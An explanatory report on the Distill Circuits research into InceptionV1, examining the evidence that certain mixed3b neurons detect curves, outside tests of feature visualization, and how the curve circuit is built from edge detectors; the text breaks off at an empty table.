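# The InceptionV1 circuits project and the time it takes to understand a released model

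## InceptionV1 and the Distill Circuits project

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A team, most of them at Google, published it in September 2014, the year it won the ImageNet image-classification contest. Between March 2020 and April 2021, a group centred on OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. The articles explain what individual parts of the network detect and how they detect it. InceptionV1 is small and not very accurate by the standards of 2026, and it is now of interest mainly because people have studied it so closely.

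ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The 2014 contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of them for training and tested the resulting programs on 100,000 others. Some categories, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, are hard even for people to tell apart. The contest ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which a program's five best guesses did not include the right category. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) report an error of 6.67% for their entry, against 7.32% for the runner-up and 16.4% for the 2012 winner. Their entry averaged the answers of seven networks over 144 croppings of each photograph. One network with one cropping had an error of 10.07%, which is a better guide to the performance the Circuits articles set out to explain, because they study a single network.

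Training adjusted InceptionV1's weights, the numbers inside the network, in many small steps so that its answers on the training photographs came closer to the labels. The layer-by-layer figures that Szegedy and colleagues give add up to about 6.8 million weights. Nobody programmed the network to find ears or wheels, so any detectors inside it are by-products of this training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curve Detectors* that the training rewarded correct categories, which are many steps removed from curves.

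### Neurons, weights and layers

A network of this kind works in layers. Each layer takes in a grid of numbers and puts out a new grid. The first input is the photograph itself, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The basic operation is convolution, in which a small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the input. At each stop the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one entry of the output (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

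Nine weights are enough to detect a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. They form a three-by-three kernel with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Suppose a five-by-five grey image has three dark columns on the left, with pixel value 0, and two bright columns on the right, with pixel value 1. Over a uniform patch, dark or bright, the products of weights and pixel values sum to 0. Where the kernel straddles the boundary, each of its three rows contributes 1, so the sum is 3. The kernel fits into the image at nine places, so the output is a three-by-three grid, with 0, 3, 3 in each row.

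If dark and bright swap sides, the sum at the edge becomes −3. InceptionV1 passes every such sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A neuron "fires" when its output after this step is above zero, so the detector does not fire for the reversed edge. A second kernel with all its signs flipped would detect the reversed edge, and a neuron in the next layer that adds the two outputs would fire for a vertical edge of either kind. Without the ReLU, the 3 and the −3 would cancel, and that neuron would give the same output for an edge as for a blank wall. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that neurons in the model's second layer combine edge detectors with their own negatives in this way, and so respond to an edge whichever side is dark.

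The kernel in the example produces nine numbers, one for each position, but it is only one detector. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a neuron at a single position from a channel, the output of the same detector at every position. The Circuits articles generally use "neuron" for the whole channel, and this report does the same from here on. This definition leaves far fewer neurons to explain. One of the layers discussed below, mixed3b, applies 480 detectors at 784 positions each, so it produces 376,320 numbers for every photograph but has only 480 neurons.

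In a real layer, each neuron takes input from many neurons and has a separate small grid of weights for each of them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that the weights between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the layer before form a two-dimensional array, arranged by relative position. A five-by-five kernel therefore has 25 weights for each pair of neurons. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron, when it fires at that position, increases the later neuron's activation, and a negative weight means that it decreases it. OpenAI's introduction to Microscope, an online catalogue of neurons, gives the example of a car detector that takes input from a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous layer. The positions of the weights matter as much as their signs, because the car detector's weights favour windows in the upper part of its field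 and wheels in the lower part.

That field is the neuron's receptive field, the region of the photograph that can affect its output at one position. In the toy example it is three pixels across. It widens with depth because each neuron takes input from neurons that already cover a patch of the photograph. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width as one pixel plus, for each layer, the kernel's width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. The stride is the number of places the kernel moves at each step. InceptionV1's first kernel is seven pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, so the first receptive field is seven pixels across. The next layer is a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each three-by-three window. It adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels, for a total of eleven.

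The network begins with three plain convolutional layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, followed by nine larger units that Szegedy and colleagues call Inception modules. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 kernels and a pooling branch in parallel, then stacks their outputs. Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers with weights, but the Circuits articles mostly treat a whole module as one layer, which gives twelve. Each module's name is "mixed" plus a digit for the stage and a letter for the order within it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses the same names but shortens mixed3a to 3a, so the label 3b:379 means neuron 379 of layer mixed3b.

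| Layer | Positions | Neurons | Receptive field (pixels across) | Examples of what neurons detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 | edges, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 | edges, with some freedom of position |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 | lines, corners, tiny curves, textures |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | up to 59 | curves, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | up to 91 | object boundaries, spirals, parted fur |
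| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | up to 171 | fur texture, more complex curved shapes |
| mixed4b to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512, 512, 528, 832 | up to more than the whole image | dog heads, wheels, windows, cars |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832, 1,024 | up to more than the whole image | balls, and combinations close to the final categories |

The grid sizes and neuron counts come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the receptive fields follow from their kernel sizes and strides, using the widest branch of each module. The first five layers, through mixed3b, hold 1,056 neurons and make up what the Circuits articles call early vision. The articles give a total of around 10,000 neurons for the whole network, but the twelve layers in the table total 5,808. The larger figure presumably includes neurons that the table omits, such as those in the narrow intermediate steps inside each module.

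The last column also reflects what the training photographs contained. About a hundred of the 1,000 categories are kinds of dog, and many of the network's neurons respond to snouts, fur and dog heads.

### The Circuits thread and its three claims

The Circuits group set out to go through a model "neuron by neuron", in the words of Distill's introduction to the thread, and understand each neuron along with its connections, whereas most earlier research on the inner workings of neural networks, or interpretability, had looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. InceptionV1 suited the group's approach because its 10,000 neurons seemed few enough for a group to study.

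Voss and colleagues compare the task to reverse engineering a program's logic from its compiled machine code. The weights correspond to the machine instructions and the neurons to variables that nobody has named. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the work into two steps: understand all the neurons correctly, then understand the weights that connect them. The order matters because a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.8 between two neurons without knowing what the neurons detect. Researchers can read the exact strength of every connection in an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists can at best map which cells in a brain connect to which.

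Six people then at OpenAI wrote the opening article: Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. The thread as a whole also credits Chelsea Voss, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim. Anyone could join the discussion in an open chat channel. Olah counted about ten researchers from several institutions working on circuits projects in 2020. The thread's page lists nine articles. Most cover either a single pattern in the weights or a single family of neurons, meaning neurons in one layer that detect variants of the same thing.

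Distill invited experts from neighbouring fields to add critical comments, but told readers to treat the material as early-stage exploratory research, less finished than an ordinary Distill paper. Earlier authors in the thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The articles are therefore best read as the findings of one closely knit group rather than as results that outsiders had confirmed, though much of the underlying data is open to inspection.

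*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article, makes three claims about neural networks in general, using InceptionV1 as its main source of examples.

- **Features.** The basic units of a network are features, properties of the input that the network represents through single neurons or combinations of neurons, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these rigorously too.
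- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

The article calls these claims "deliberately speculative" and compares them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong. Researchers disagreed about the features claim at the time. Some took it almost for granted that individual neurons track meaningful things, while others held that networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns and that the apparent ear and wheel detectors were misreadings. The claim about circuits depends on the one about features, for the reason Olah gave in his talk.

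*Zoom In* notes that research on circuits could continue even if universality turned out to be false, but that this would change what the research is useful for. If networks share features, explaining one makes it easier to explain the next, and researchers could eventually compile something like a periodic table of visual features. Otherwise, they would have to explain each important network from scratch, so they would need to pick a handful and hope that these "stop changing every year".

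The focus soon moved from vision models to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and which underlie chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a later series on language models, lists the Distill articles as its predecessor. Its December 2021 paper began with small toy models, much simpler than the systems people used.

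In his 2020 talk, Olah said that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and argued that fully understanding just one, however much effort it took, would profoundly change the debate. InceptionV1 was his obvious candidate. The first Circuits article appeared about five and a half years after InceptionV1 was published, and even then *Zoom In* described the work as having "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Whether the delay or the incomplete result helps predict how long language models will take to understand, and how completely, depends on what the Circuits group found and what took up the time.

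## The evidence that a neuron detects curves

The Circuits group studied ten neurons in layer mixed3b, which it calls curve detectors, more closely than any others. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes them as probably the best-characterised neurons in the network. Each fires most strongly for curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and the ten differ mainly in the orientation of the curve. A circle of that size is about 120 pixels across, but a mixed3b neuron can cover only 91 pixels, so each neuron receives only an arc.

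Curves made a useful test case because they fall between edges, which researchers broadly agree networks detect, and ears and cars, whose detection is disputed. A program can also draw curves in any size and orientation, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels. Even so, the group spent months on these neurons after expecting to need about a week.

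### What "detects curves" means

In the glossary of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call a feature meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property of the input that people can put into words, even if the response is noisy or imperfect. They don't count a neuron as a curve detector if it uses curves to detect something else, such as a circle or a spiral, or if it responds to straight lines or sharp corners.

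It is fairly easy to show that a curve is in view when one of the ten neurons fires strongly. The group also wanted to establish four other claims, and it treated them separately because people who disagree about a neuron often have different claims in mind. Causality means that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear with curves in photographs. Generality means that the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and across a wide range of radii. Purity means that the neuron has no second function. The family claim is that the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

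A neuron can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A neuron that detected the numerals on clock faces would often fire when a curve was in view, but the curve would not be the cause. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The group calls neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron could respond to curves as reliably as any curve detector and still fail on purity. Purity is the hardest of the four conditions to establish because it must hold even for images nobody has tried.

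Whether a neuron seems pure also depends on how researchers describe it. A neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, at first looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans, viewed from an angle. The neuron is impure if described as a curve detector, but its responses are about what one would expect from a detector of tilted circles. The group gives this case as an example of how subjective the work can be.

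### Images made for the neuron, and photographs that excite it

*Zoom In* lists seven arguments that the ten neurons detect curves. Three adapt classic methods for studying animal vision, and three depend on the network's weights. The remaining one uses feature visualization, which makes an image that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible.

The process starts with an image of random noise. A program works out how to change each pixel to increase the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps. For the ten neurons in mixed3b, the result is always a picture of curves. The group took this as evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, because the starting image was only noise and the program added everything else to make the neuron fire more. A photograph can't provide the same evidence, because if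 a photograph of a clock excites a neuron, the cause could be the rim, the hands or the numerals.

A single optimized image may show only one of several things that a neuron responds to. The researchers therefore also optimized sets of images with a diversity term, which favors images that differ from each other. This produces cats, foxes and cars for neuron 4e:55 but more curves for the curve detectors, which is good evidence that the curve detectors don't respond as strongly to anything else.

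Feature visualization is weaker evidence about a neuron's weaker responses. The group points out that a neuron could respond strongly to curves and weakly to some unrelated class of images, and that feature visualization would never show the weak response. Without constraints, the program also finds images full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron but don't occur in photographs. To get a recognisable picture, researchers shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps and choose a mathematical representation that limits fine detail. The final picture therefore reflects these choices as well as the neuron. *Feature Visualization* had already warned in 2017 that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself.

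In the pictures, the two sides of the curve also tend to have opposite colours, and short lines stick out from it at right angles. The group calls these lines combing. It suggests that they might reflect the spokes or markings on many curved objects, such as wheels and clocks, that they might help with detecting fur, or that they might be a side effect of how the network builds the detector. The group found no clear favourite among these explanations.

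The second argument, from dataset examples, uses ordinary ImageNet photographs. The photographs that excite a curve detector most strongly reliably show curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately tend to show worse curves or curves at a slightly different angle. This is evidence of how the neuron behaves in practice, over its whole range of activation. However, correlation is again a problem with photographs, because many of the images that most excite 3b:379, one of the ten neurons, are of clocks.

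The group used attribution, which divides the neuron's activation among its inputs, to find out what in a photograph excites the neuron. The activation before the ReLU is essentially a weighted sum, so researchers can multiply each input by its weight to see how much it added or took away. (For the curve detectors, this ignores one extra ReLU inside the module.) The group then used feature visualization to turn these contributions into a picture laid over the photograph. The pictures showed curves, which suggests that the clocks excite the neuron because they are round.

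### Neuron 3b:379 on ordinary photographs

The group concentrated on 3b:379 because some of the experiments needed a lot of manual work. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Its average output before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually well below the threshold for firing. Above that threshold, frequency falls exponentially as activation increases, so strong responses are very rare.

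The researchers sampled random images from every level of activation. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the neuron's feature visualization. Weak positive activations came from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or flawed in some other way. Around zero, most images showed straight lines or had no arcs, though a few contained curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's best orientation. The response fades as the curve gets worse, which is better evidence that the neuron detects curves than the strongest examples alone would be.

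Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, 100 units wide, so the rare strong responses were well represented. He sorted the images into four groups:

- curves with an orientation similar to the feature visualization, extending across most of the image
- imperfect curves with at least one significant defect
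- images without a curve
- opposing curves, more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation

The labels corresponded well to the level of activation, and at high activations the images were overwhelmingly curves.

High activations, though, are too rare to see on a plot of how often each activation level occurs. Most of 3b:379's activations are weak, and many of the images that produce them did not get a curve label. Whether the neuron counts as a curve detector therefore depends on how much weight these weak activations deserve.

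The group addressed this by weighting each activation level by its size. A level *a* contributes *a* × *p*(*a*) to the neuron's expected value, or average activation, where *p*(*a*) is how often that level occurs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on 900 out of 1,000 images, 10 on another 90 and 300 on the last 10. The total activation is 900 + 3,000 = 3,900. If the ten strongest images and nine of the weak ones show curves, only 19 of the 100 images that make the neuron fire show curves, but those 19 supply 3,090 of the 3,900 units, or 79%.

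This weighting makes sense because an activation of 300 has thirty times the effect of an activation of 10 on the sums in the next layer. The measure may even understate the importance of strong responses, since a pooling step passes on only the largest value in its window. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together make up 55% of the expected value.

That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. The group attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Labelling errors are plausible, because after looking at hundreds of curves Cammarata began to see afterimages and couldn't always tell whether a faint curve was there. Attribution pictures revealed subtle curves in many of the images he hadn't labelled as curves, and the group concluded that in these cases the neuron is better than a person at finding them.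 But those pictures come from the same network, and the group used them to explain away disagreements with the one person who labelled the images. Labels from several outsiders would have been a better check.

### Why the group did not report precision and recall

Researchers usually score a detector by its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall, the share of real cases that it finds. The group chose not to plot these for 3b:379. It was mainly concerned about recall, because the neuron doesn't fire in the great majority of cases, and even a low rate of labelling errors among those cases would dominate the result.

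Suppose that 100,000 images include 500 clear curves in the right orientation and that a neuron fires for all of them. If it is silent on 89,000 of the others and a labeller mistakes 1% of those for curves, the neuron will appear to have missed 890 curves. Its measured recall will be 500 out of 1,390, or 36%, although its true recall is 100%. In the group's own data, the neuron did seem to fire weakly or not at all for most of the images labelled as curves. The group attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

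The concern is reasonable, but leaving out recall can let through a description that is too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that fires for pets and is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires for the first three. "Animal" gets a perfect score if one checks only the images that make the neuron fire, and "dog" gets a perfect score if one checks only whether dogs make it fire. One score that accounts for both kinds of error takes the number of pictures that fit the description and make the neuron fire, and divides it by the number that do at least one of these. It gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". Only five of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested passed their basic checks for descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. Precision and recall each failed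 when used alone.

The 55% figure is based only on activity that occurs when the neuron fires, so a broader description, such as "curves, corners and edges", would score at least as high. The description "animal" benefits from the same weakness. Curves that the neuron misses don't lower the figure.

Looking only at the images that excite a neuron most strongly can mislead researchers about what it detects. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) re-examined neurons that other researchers had described as object detectors. Part of the earlier evidence was that, of the 60 images that most excited each neuron, most showed the same object. Gale and colleagues tested the neurons on whole sets of labelled images and found that the most selective ones missed many examples of their object, fired for many images without it, or both. They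 concentrated on an older network, AlexNet, but a smaller check that included GoogLeNet neurons gave similar results. ImageNet has labels for objects but not for curves, so a comparable test of the curve detectors needs images whose contents researchers know in advance.

### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The third argument uses such images. The group wrote a program that draws curves, varied their orientation and curvature, and recorded the neurons' activation for each combination. The drawings that excited the neurons most raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset, and were similar in orientation and curvature to the curves in the neurons' feature visualizations. The neurons were very sensitive to orientation but responded to a wide range of radii, and their activation changed little when the group filled in the shapes or coloured them.

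Plain drawings of arcs give stronger evidence of causality than photographs, because they have no numerals or clock hands that might excite the neuron. They also give the most direct evidence of generality. The range of orientations that excites a neuron widens as the curve gets tighter. This fits the geometry, since a tightly curved line contains more directions than a gently curved one, and a full circle contains them all.

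However, the neurons' tolerance for different radii suggests that they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the neurons do respond partially to edges in a narrow band of orientations. To test this, the group drew angles made of two straight lines. An angle excited a neuron when one side lined up with a tangent to the neuron's curve, and most strongly when both sides did, which is when the angle most resembles a curve. The group then rounded the corner in stages, and each rounder shape produced a higher maximum response than the last. So the neurons respond to edges and angles to the extent that these resemble curves. The experiment can't rule out responses to shapes the group didn't test.

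Plots of the responses to the same drawings showed thin streaks where a barely perceptible change in a curve's orientation or curvature altered the activation by several standard deviations. The group calls the curve detectors fragile and reports that the problem appears as early as the edge detectors of the second layer, conv2d1. These changes involved only two properties of a simple drawing, so the group expects that someone free to alter every pixel could find worse ones. "Detects curves" therefore describes the neuron's behaviour well over many images but doesn't reliably predict its exact output on any one of them.

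The fourth argument, joint tuning, concerns the whole family of curve detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains that a tuning curve, a standard tool of neuroscience, shows how a neuron's response changes with a parameter. Here the parameter is rotation. The group rotated photographs that excited one curve detector and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its own orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next began.

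If the ten neurons are rotated copies of one detector, rotating the image should have the same effect as swapping the neurons around. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them this way. The result makes it unlikely that the neurons detect ten different objects that happen to have curved outlines, but it would not reveal a second trigger that all ten shared and that also rotated with the image. The neurons also cover the circle less completely than the family claim suggests, because some orientations fall into gaps between them.

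### Three arguments from the weights

The other three arguments concern how the neurons are connected, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) develops them in full. First, the weights leading into a curve detector form a recognisable method for finding curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in these weights that anything else makes the neuron fire, though they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. Second, neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to detect things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This shows what the rest of the network uses the signal for, but the signal could still contain something else. Third, the group set the weights of a new detector by hand, following its own account of the method, and the result behaved much like the original. This shows that the method is enough to detect curves, but not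 whether the trained neurons do anything more.

Olah and colleagues conclude from the seven arguments that curves cause the neurons to fire and that each neuron responds to a different orientation. They accept that the arguments can't exclude other stimuli, but conclude that any others must be rare or have a weaker effect. They add that this seems to meet the standard of evidence in neuroscience. In InceptionV1, however, researchers can read every weight, so they could in principle explain the small weights that remain unexplained.

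### Outside tests of feature visualization

Feature visualization is the best known of the seven arguments and the one other researchers have tested most. Several experiments used InceptionV1 itself and images made with the 2017 method.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a neuron will do. Participants saw nine images that excited a neuron strongly and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it. In some trials the reference images were feature visualizations, and in others they were photographs from ImageNet, included as a simple baseline. The first experiment covered 45 neurons and the second 80, from all four branches of the Inception modules.

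*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addressed causes more directly. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies, covering part of each with a plain square. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the neuron more. Someone who knows what causes the neuron to fire should be able to tell which square hides it. The researchers recruited 323 people online and compared feature visualizations with photographs, blurred photographs, a mixture of synthetic images and photographs, and no reference images.

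| Task | Participants | No reference images | Feature visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment (2020) | 10 | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between two photographs, second experiment (2020) | 23 | – | 72% | 91% |
| Choose between two covered copies (2021) | 50 per condition | 60% | 67–68% | 66–67%, including blurred and mixed sets |

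Guessing would be correct 50% of the time in every case. In the 2020 experiments, feature visualizations were clearly informative, but photographs were more informative, and people answered faster and more confidently with them. Experts did no better than lay participants. Participants did not score significantly higher on neurons that researchers had chosen as easy to interpret than on random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

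These scores come from an easy version of the task. One of the two photographs was always among those that excited the neuron most and the other among those that excited it least, and Borowski and colleagues say they designed the experiments to measure the best possible performance. The task also can't separate causes from correlations. If most of the reference photographs show clocks, a participant can choose the new photograph of a clock without realising that the neuron responds to its rim. Participants could therefore score higher with reference photographs even if feature visualizations were better at isolating causes, as *Feature Visualization* had claimed.

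The 2021 results weaken that defence. On a task where knowing the causes should have helped, feature visualizations raised accuracy by only seven or eight percentage points over no images, and photographs did about as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have given 63% accuracy. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only slightly higher than the online participants.

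However, the 2021 test has little direct bearing on the curve detectors. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from two of the four branches of each module, the 3×3 branch and the pooling branch. Gorton notes that the curve detectors in mixed3b are mostly in the 5×5 branch. The covering square was also 90 pixels wide, almost as wide as the receptive field of a mixed3b neuron. For neurons in such early layers, the task tests whether people can find the place in a photograph that excites the neuron, but it is a weak test of whether they know which pattern there excites it.

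Some of the weakness may also come from the 2017 method rather than from feature visualization in general. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 174 participants, on the output layers of three other networks, in which the choice of visualization method significantly affected accuracy. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 people compared images from a newer method with images from MACO, which is also more recent than the 2017 method, and found the newer method's images easier to match to what neurons encode. Better images still show only what activates a neuron most strongly.

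### Visualizations that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised the more basic objection that feature visualizations can be manipulated. They altered InceptionV1 so that feature visualizations of its last layer showed whatever the researchers chose, while the network still classified photographs almost as well as before.

The trick works because optimized images look nothing like photographs. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell the two apart with 99.49% accuracy. They then took one neuron that fires for feathers and one that fires for doughnuts, and added a new neuron that copies the first when the input is a photograph and the second when it is an optimized image. The new neuron detects feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. They repeated this throughout the last layer, and with a small change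 could make the visualizations show any picture, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy with a single guess per photograph fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This happens only if someone deliberately rewires the network, so the trick matters most to an auditor who has reason to distrust a model's developer. To see whether something similar occurs naturally, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that a class's feature visualization and photographs of the same class produce in each layer of the unaltered InceptionV1. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as photographs of unrelated classes. They became more alike only in the last third. The network therefore reaches the label "cat" through largely different processing for a photograph and for an optimized image. The check used only visualizations of the last layer, which have to pass through the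 entire network. Nobody has shown that the same happens when a visualization passes through only the few layers before mixed3b.

The paper also proves that, for almost any broad class of functions, including neural networks, knowing a function's highest and lowest points guarantees no better prediction of its other values than guessing halfway between them. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable. For example, two neurons have identical feature visualizations if both reach their maximum on the same picture of a curve and their minimum on the same blank image, even if one of them also fires at 90% of its maximum for every cat. The proof applies to someone who knows nothing about a neuron except its visualization, and the Circuits group always knew more than that. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore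 a network, not to confirm claims about it, and combining it with other methods, such as looking at photographs from the dataset.

### How much of the case for curves survives

These results considerably weaken the argument from feature visualization. The method still provides evidence that curves excite the neurons most, and it was a good way to arrive at that hypothesis, but it gives little evidence about whether the neurons respond only to curves. Olah and colleagues presented it as establishing a causal link, but that link holds for artificial images that often excite neurons far more than any photograph does.

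The argument from dataset examples holds up better, since photographs turned out to be more informative than synthetic images. But part of it depends on feature visualization, because the group used attribution pictures to explain why only 55% of the activity of 3b:379 came from images with a curve label. Multiplying inputs by weights is still sound, but someone has to interpret a synthetic picture to decide that the result shows a faint curve.

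The arguments from drawn curves and rotated photographs don't depend on feature visualization, because researchers present images whose contents they know and record how the neuron responds. Of the seven arguments, the one from drawn curves now provides most of the support for causality and generality, and the one from joint tuning provides most of the support for the family claim. The arguments from the weights depend on feature visualization only indirectly, because it was one of the ways the group found out what the earlier neurons detect.

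Gorton, who was outside the original group, repeated the drawn-curve experiment on InceptionV1 in 2024 and recovered the responses of the known curve detectors. Gorton first had to correct small differences in one processing step of a widely available copy of the model, because they changed its behaviour significantly.

Few other neurons have this much support. For a dog-head detector in a later layer, Olah and colleagues think feature visualization and dataset examples already make quite a strong argument together. They point out that other methods take much more work at that level. Drawing test images of dog heads, for instance, requires a three-dimensional model. The outside tests therefore weaken the case for the curve detectors less than the case for neurons that researchers identified from feature visualizations and dataset examples alone.

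## How the curve detectors are computed from the weights

Three of the seven arguments for the curve detectors depend on the weights into and out of them. These three arguments also support a stronger claim than the other four, namely that people can work out how InceptionV1 computes its response to a curve. Many of the circuits Olah and colleagues studied contain fewer than a dozen features, but the curve circuit is much larger, with about 50,000 weights over five layers.

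A list of those weights would describe the circuit exactly but explain almost nothing about how it works. In *Zoom In*, the group proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights. A harder test is to set all the circuit's weights from scratch, using only the explanation, and check whether the result behaves like the original. The group tried the harder test on the curve detectors and edited the weights of a circuit for dog heads. These tests can be precise because a circuit is a small part of the network, but for the same reason, researchers learn little from a success about how the whole network classifies a photograph.

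### From edges to curves

A short stretch of a curve is almost straight and runs in the direction of the curve's tangent at that point. A neuron can therefore detect a large curve by adding up the outputs of detectors for smaller pieces, as long as each piece has the right angle for its place on the curve. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 repeats this step several times, with larger pieces each time.

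The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small pattern of light and dark stripes that responds to edges at one angle. The next layer, conv2d1, has only one weight for each pair of neurons, so it can combine Gabor filters but can't arrange them in space. It adds filters with similar angles, including each filter's negative, which makes its edge detectors less sensitive to the edge's exact position and to which side is dark.

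Neurons start combining earlier features across positions in conv2d2, which has three-by-three kernels. About a quarter of its 192 neurons detect lines. Others detect tiny curves by combining short edges whose angle changes a little from one position to the next. Some of these fire most for several nested arcs of increasing radius. *Curve Detectors* suggests that these neurons help later ones tolerate a wide range of radii.

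The early curve detectors in mixed3a combine these lines and tiny curves. They resemble the ten detectors in mixed3b, but they also fire weakly for curves turned by 180 degrees, a second response that the group calls an echo. The mixed3b detectors take most of their input from early curves and lines, and they have no echoes.

The computation also uses colour. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues show that a line detector gets positive input from colour-contrast detectors when the two sides of the line differ in colour, whatever the colours are, and negative input when the colour changes along the line. This is consistent with the feature visualizations, which show opposite colours on either side of the curve.

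The circuit may also explain combing, the short perpendicular lines in those pictures. Perpendicular lines inhibit the edge detectors in conv2d1. Lines that run alongside a curve seem to weakly inhibit the curve detector, which would stop it from firing on a repeating texture. A short perpendicular line next to the curve could suppress some of the detectors for these parallel lines and so reduce that inhibition. The group lists this kind of mechanism as one of several possibilities.

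### The weights between two curve detectors

The pattern is clearest in the step from mixed3a to mixed3b. The final curve detectors have five-by-five kernels, so 25 weights connect each of them to each early curve detector. If the two neurons have the same orientation, the strong positive weights form the shape of the curve, with slightly negative or zero weights around it. If they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. If the orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on one side, where the early detector's angle fits the curve better. For example, an early detector tilted to the right matches the right shoulder of an arch better than the left.

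A simplified version with two inputs shows how the sums work. Take a mixed3b neuron that detects arches, meaning curves like the top of a circle. One early detector fires for small arches and another for small cups, which are curves like the bottom of a circle. Each has its own grid of weights:

```
From the early arch detector     From the early cup detector

  0   0   0   0   0                0   0   0   0   0
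  0   1   1   1   0                0  -1  -1  -1   0
  1   0   0   0   1               -1   0   0   0  -1
  0   0   0   0   0                0   0   0   0   0
  0   0   0   0   0                0   0   0   0   0
```

Suppose each early detector activates at 10 wherever its own kind of curve passes and, because of the echoes, at 2 wherever the opposite kind passes. An arch can pass through all five places with a nonzero weight. A cup of the same size can't, but its lowest three points can lie on the three weights in the second row while its ends turn up into the first row.

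| | Aligned curve (arch) | Opposed curve (cup) |
|---|---|---|
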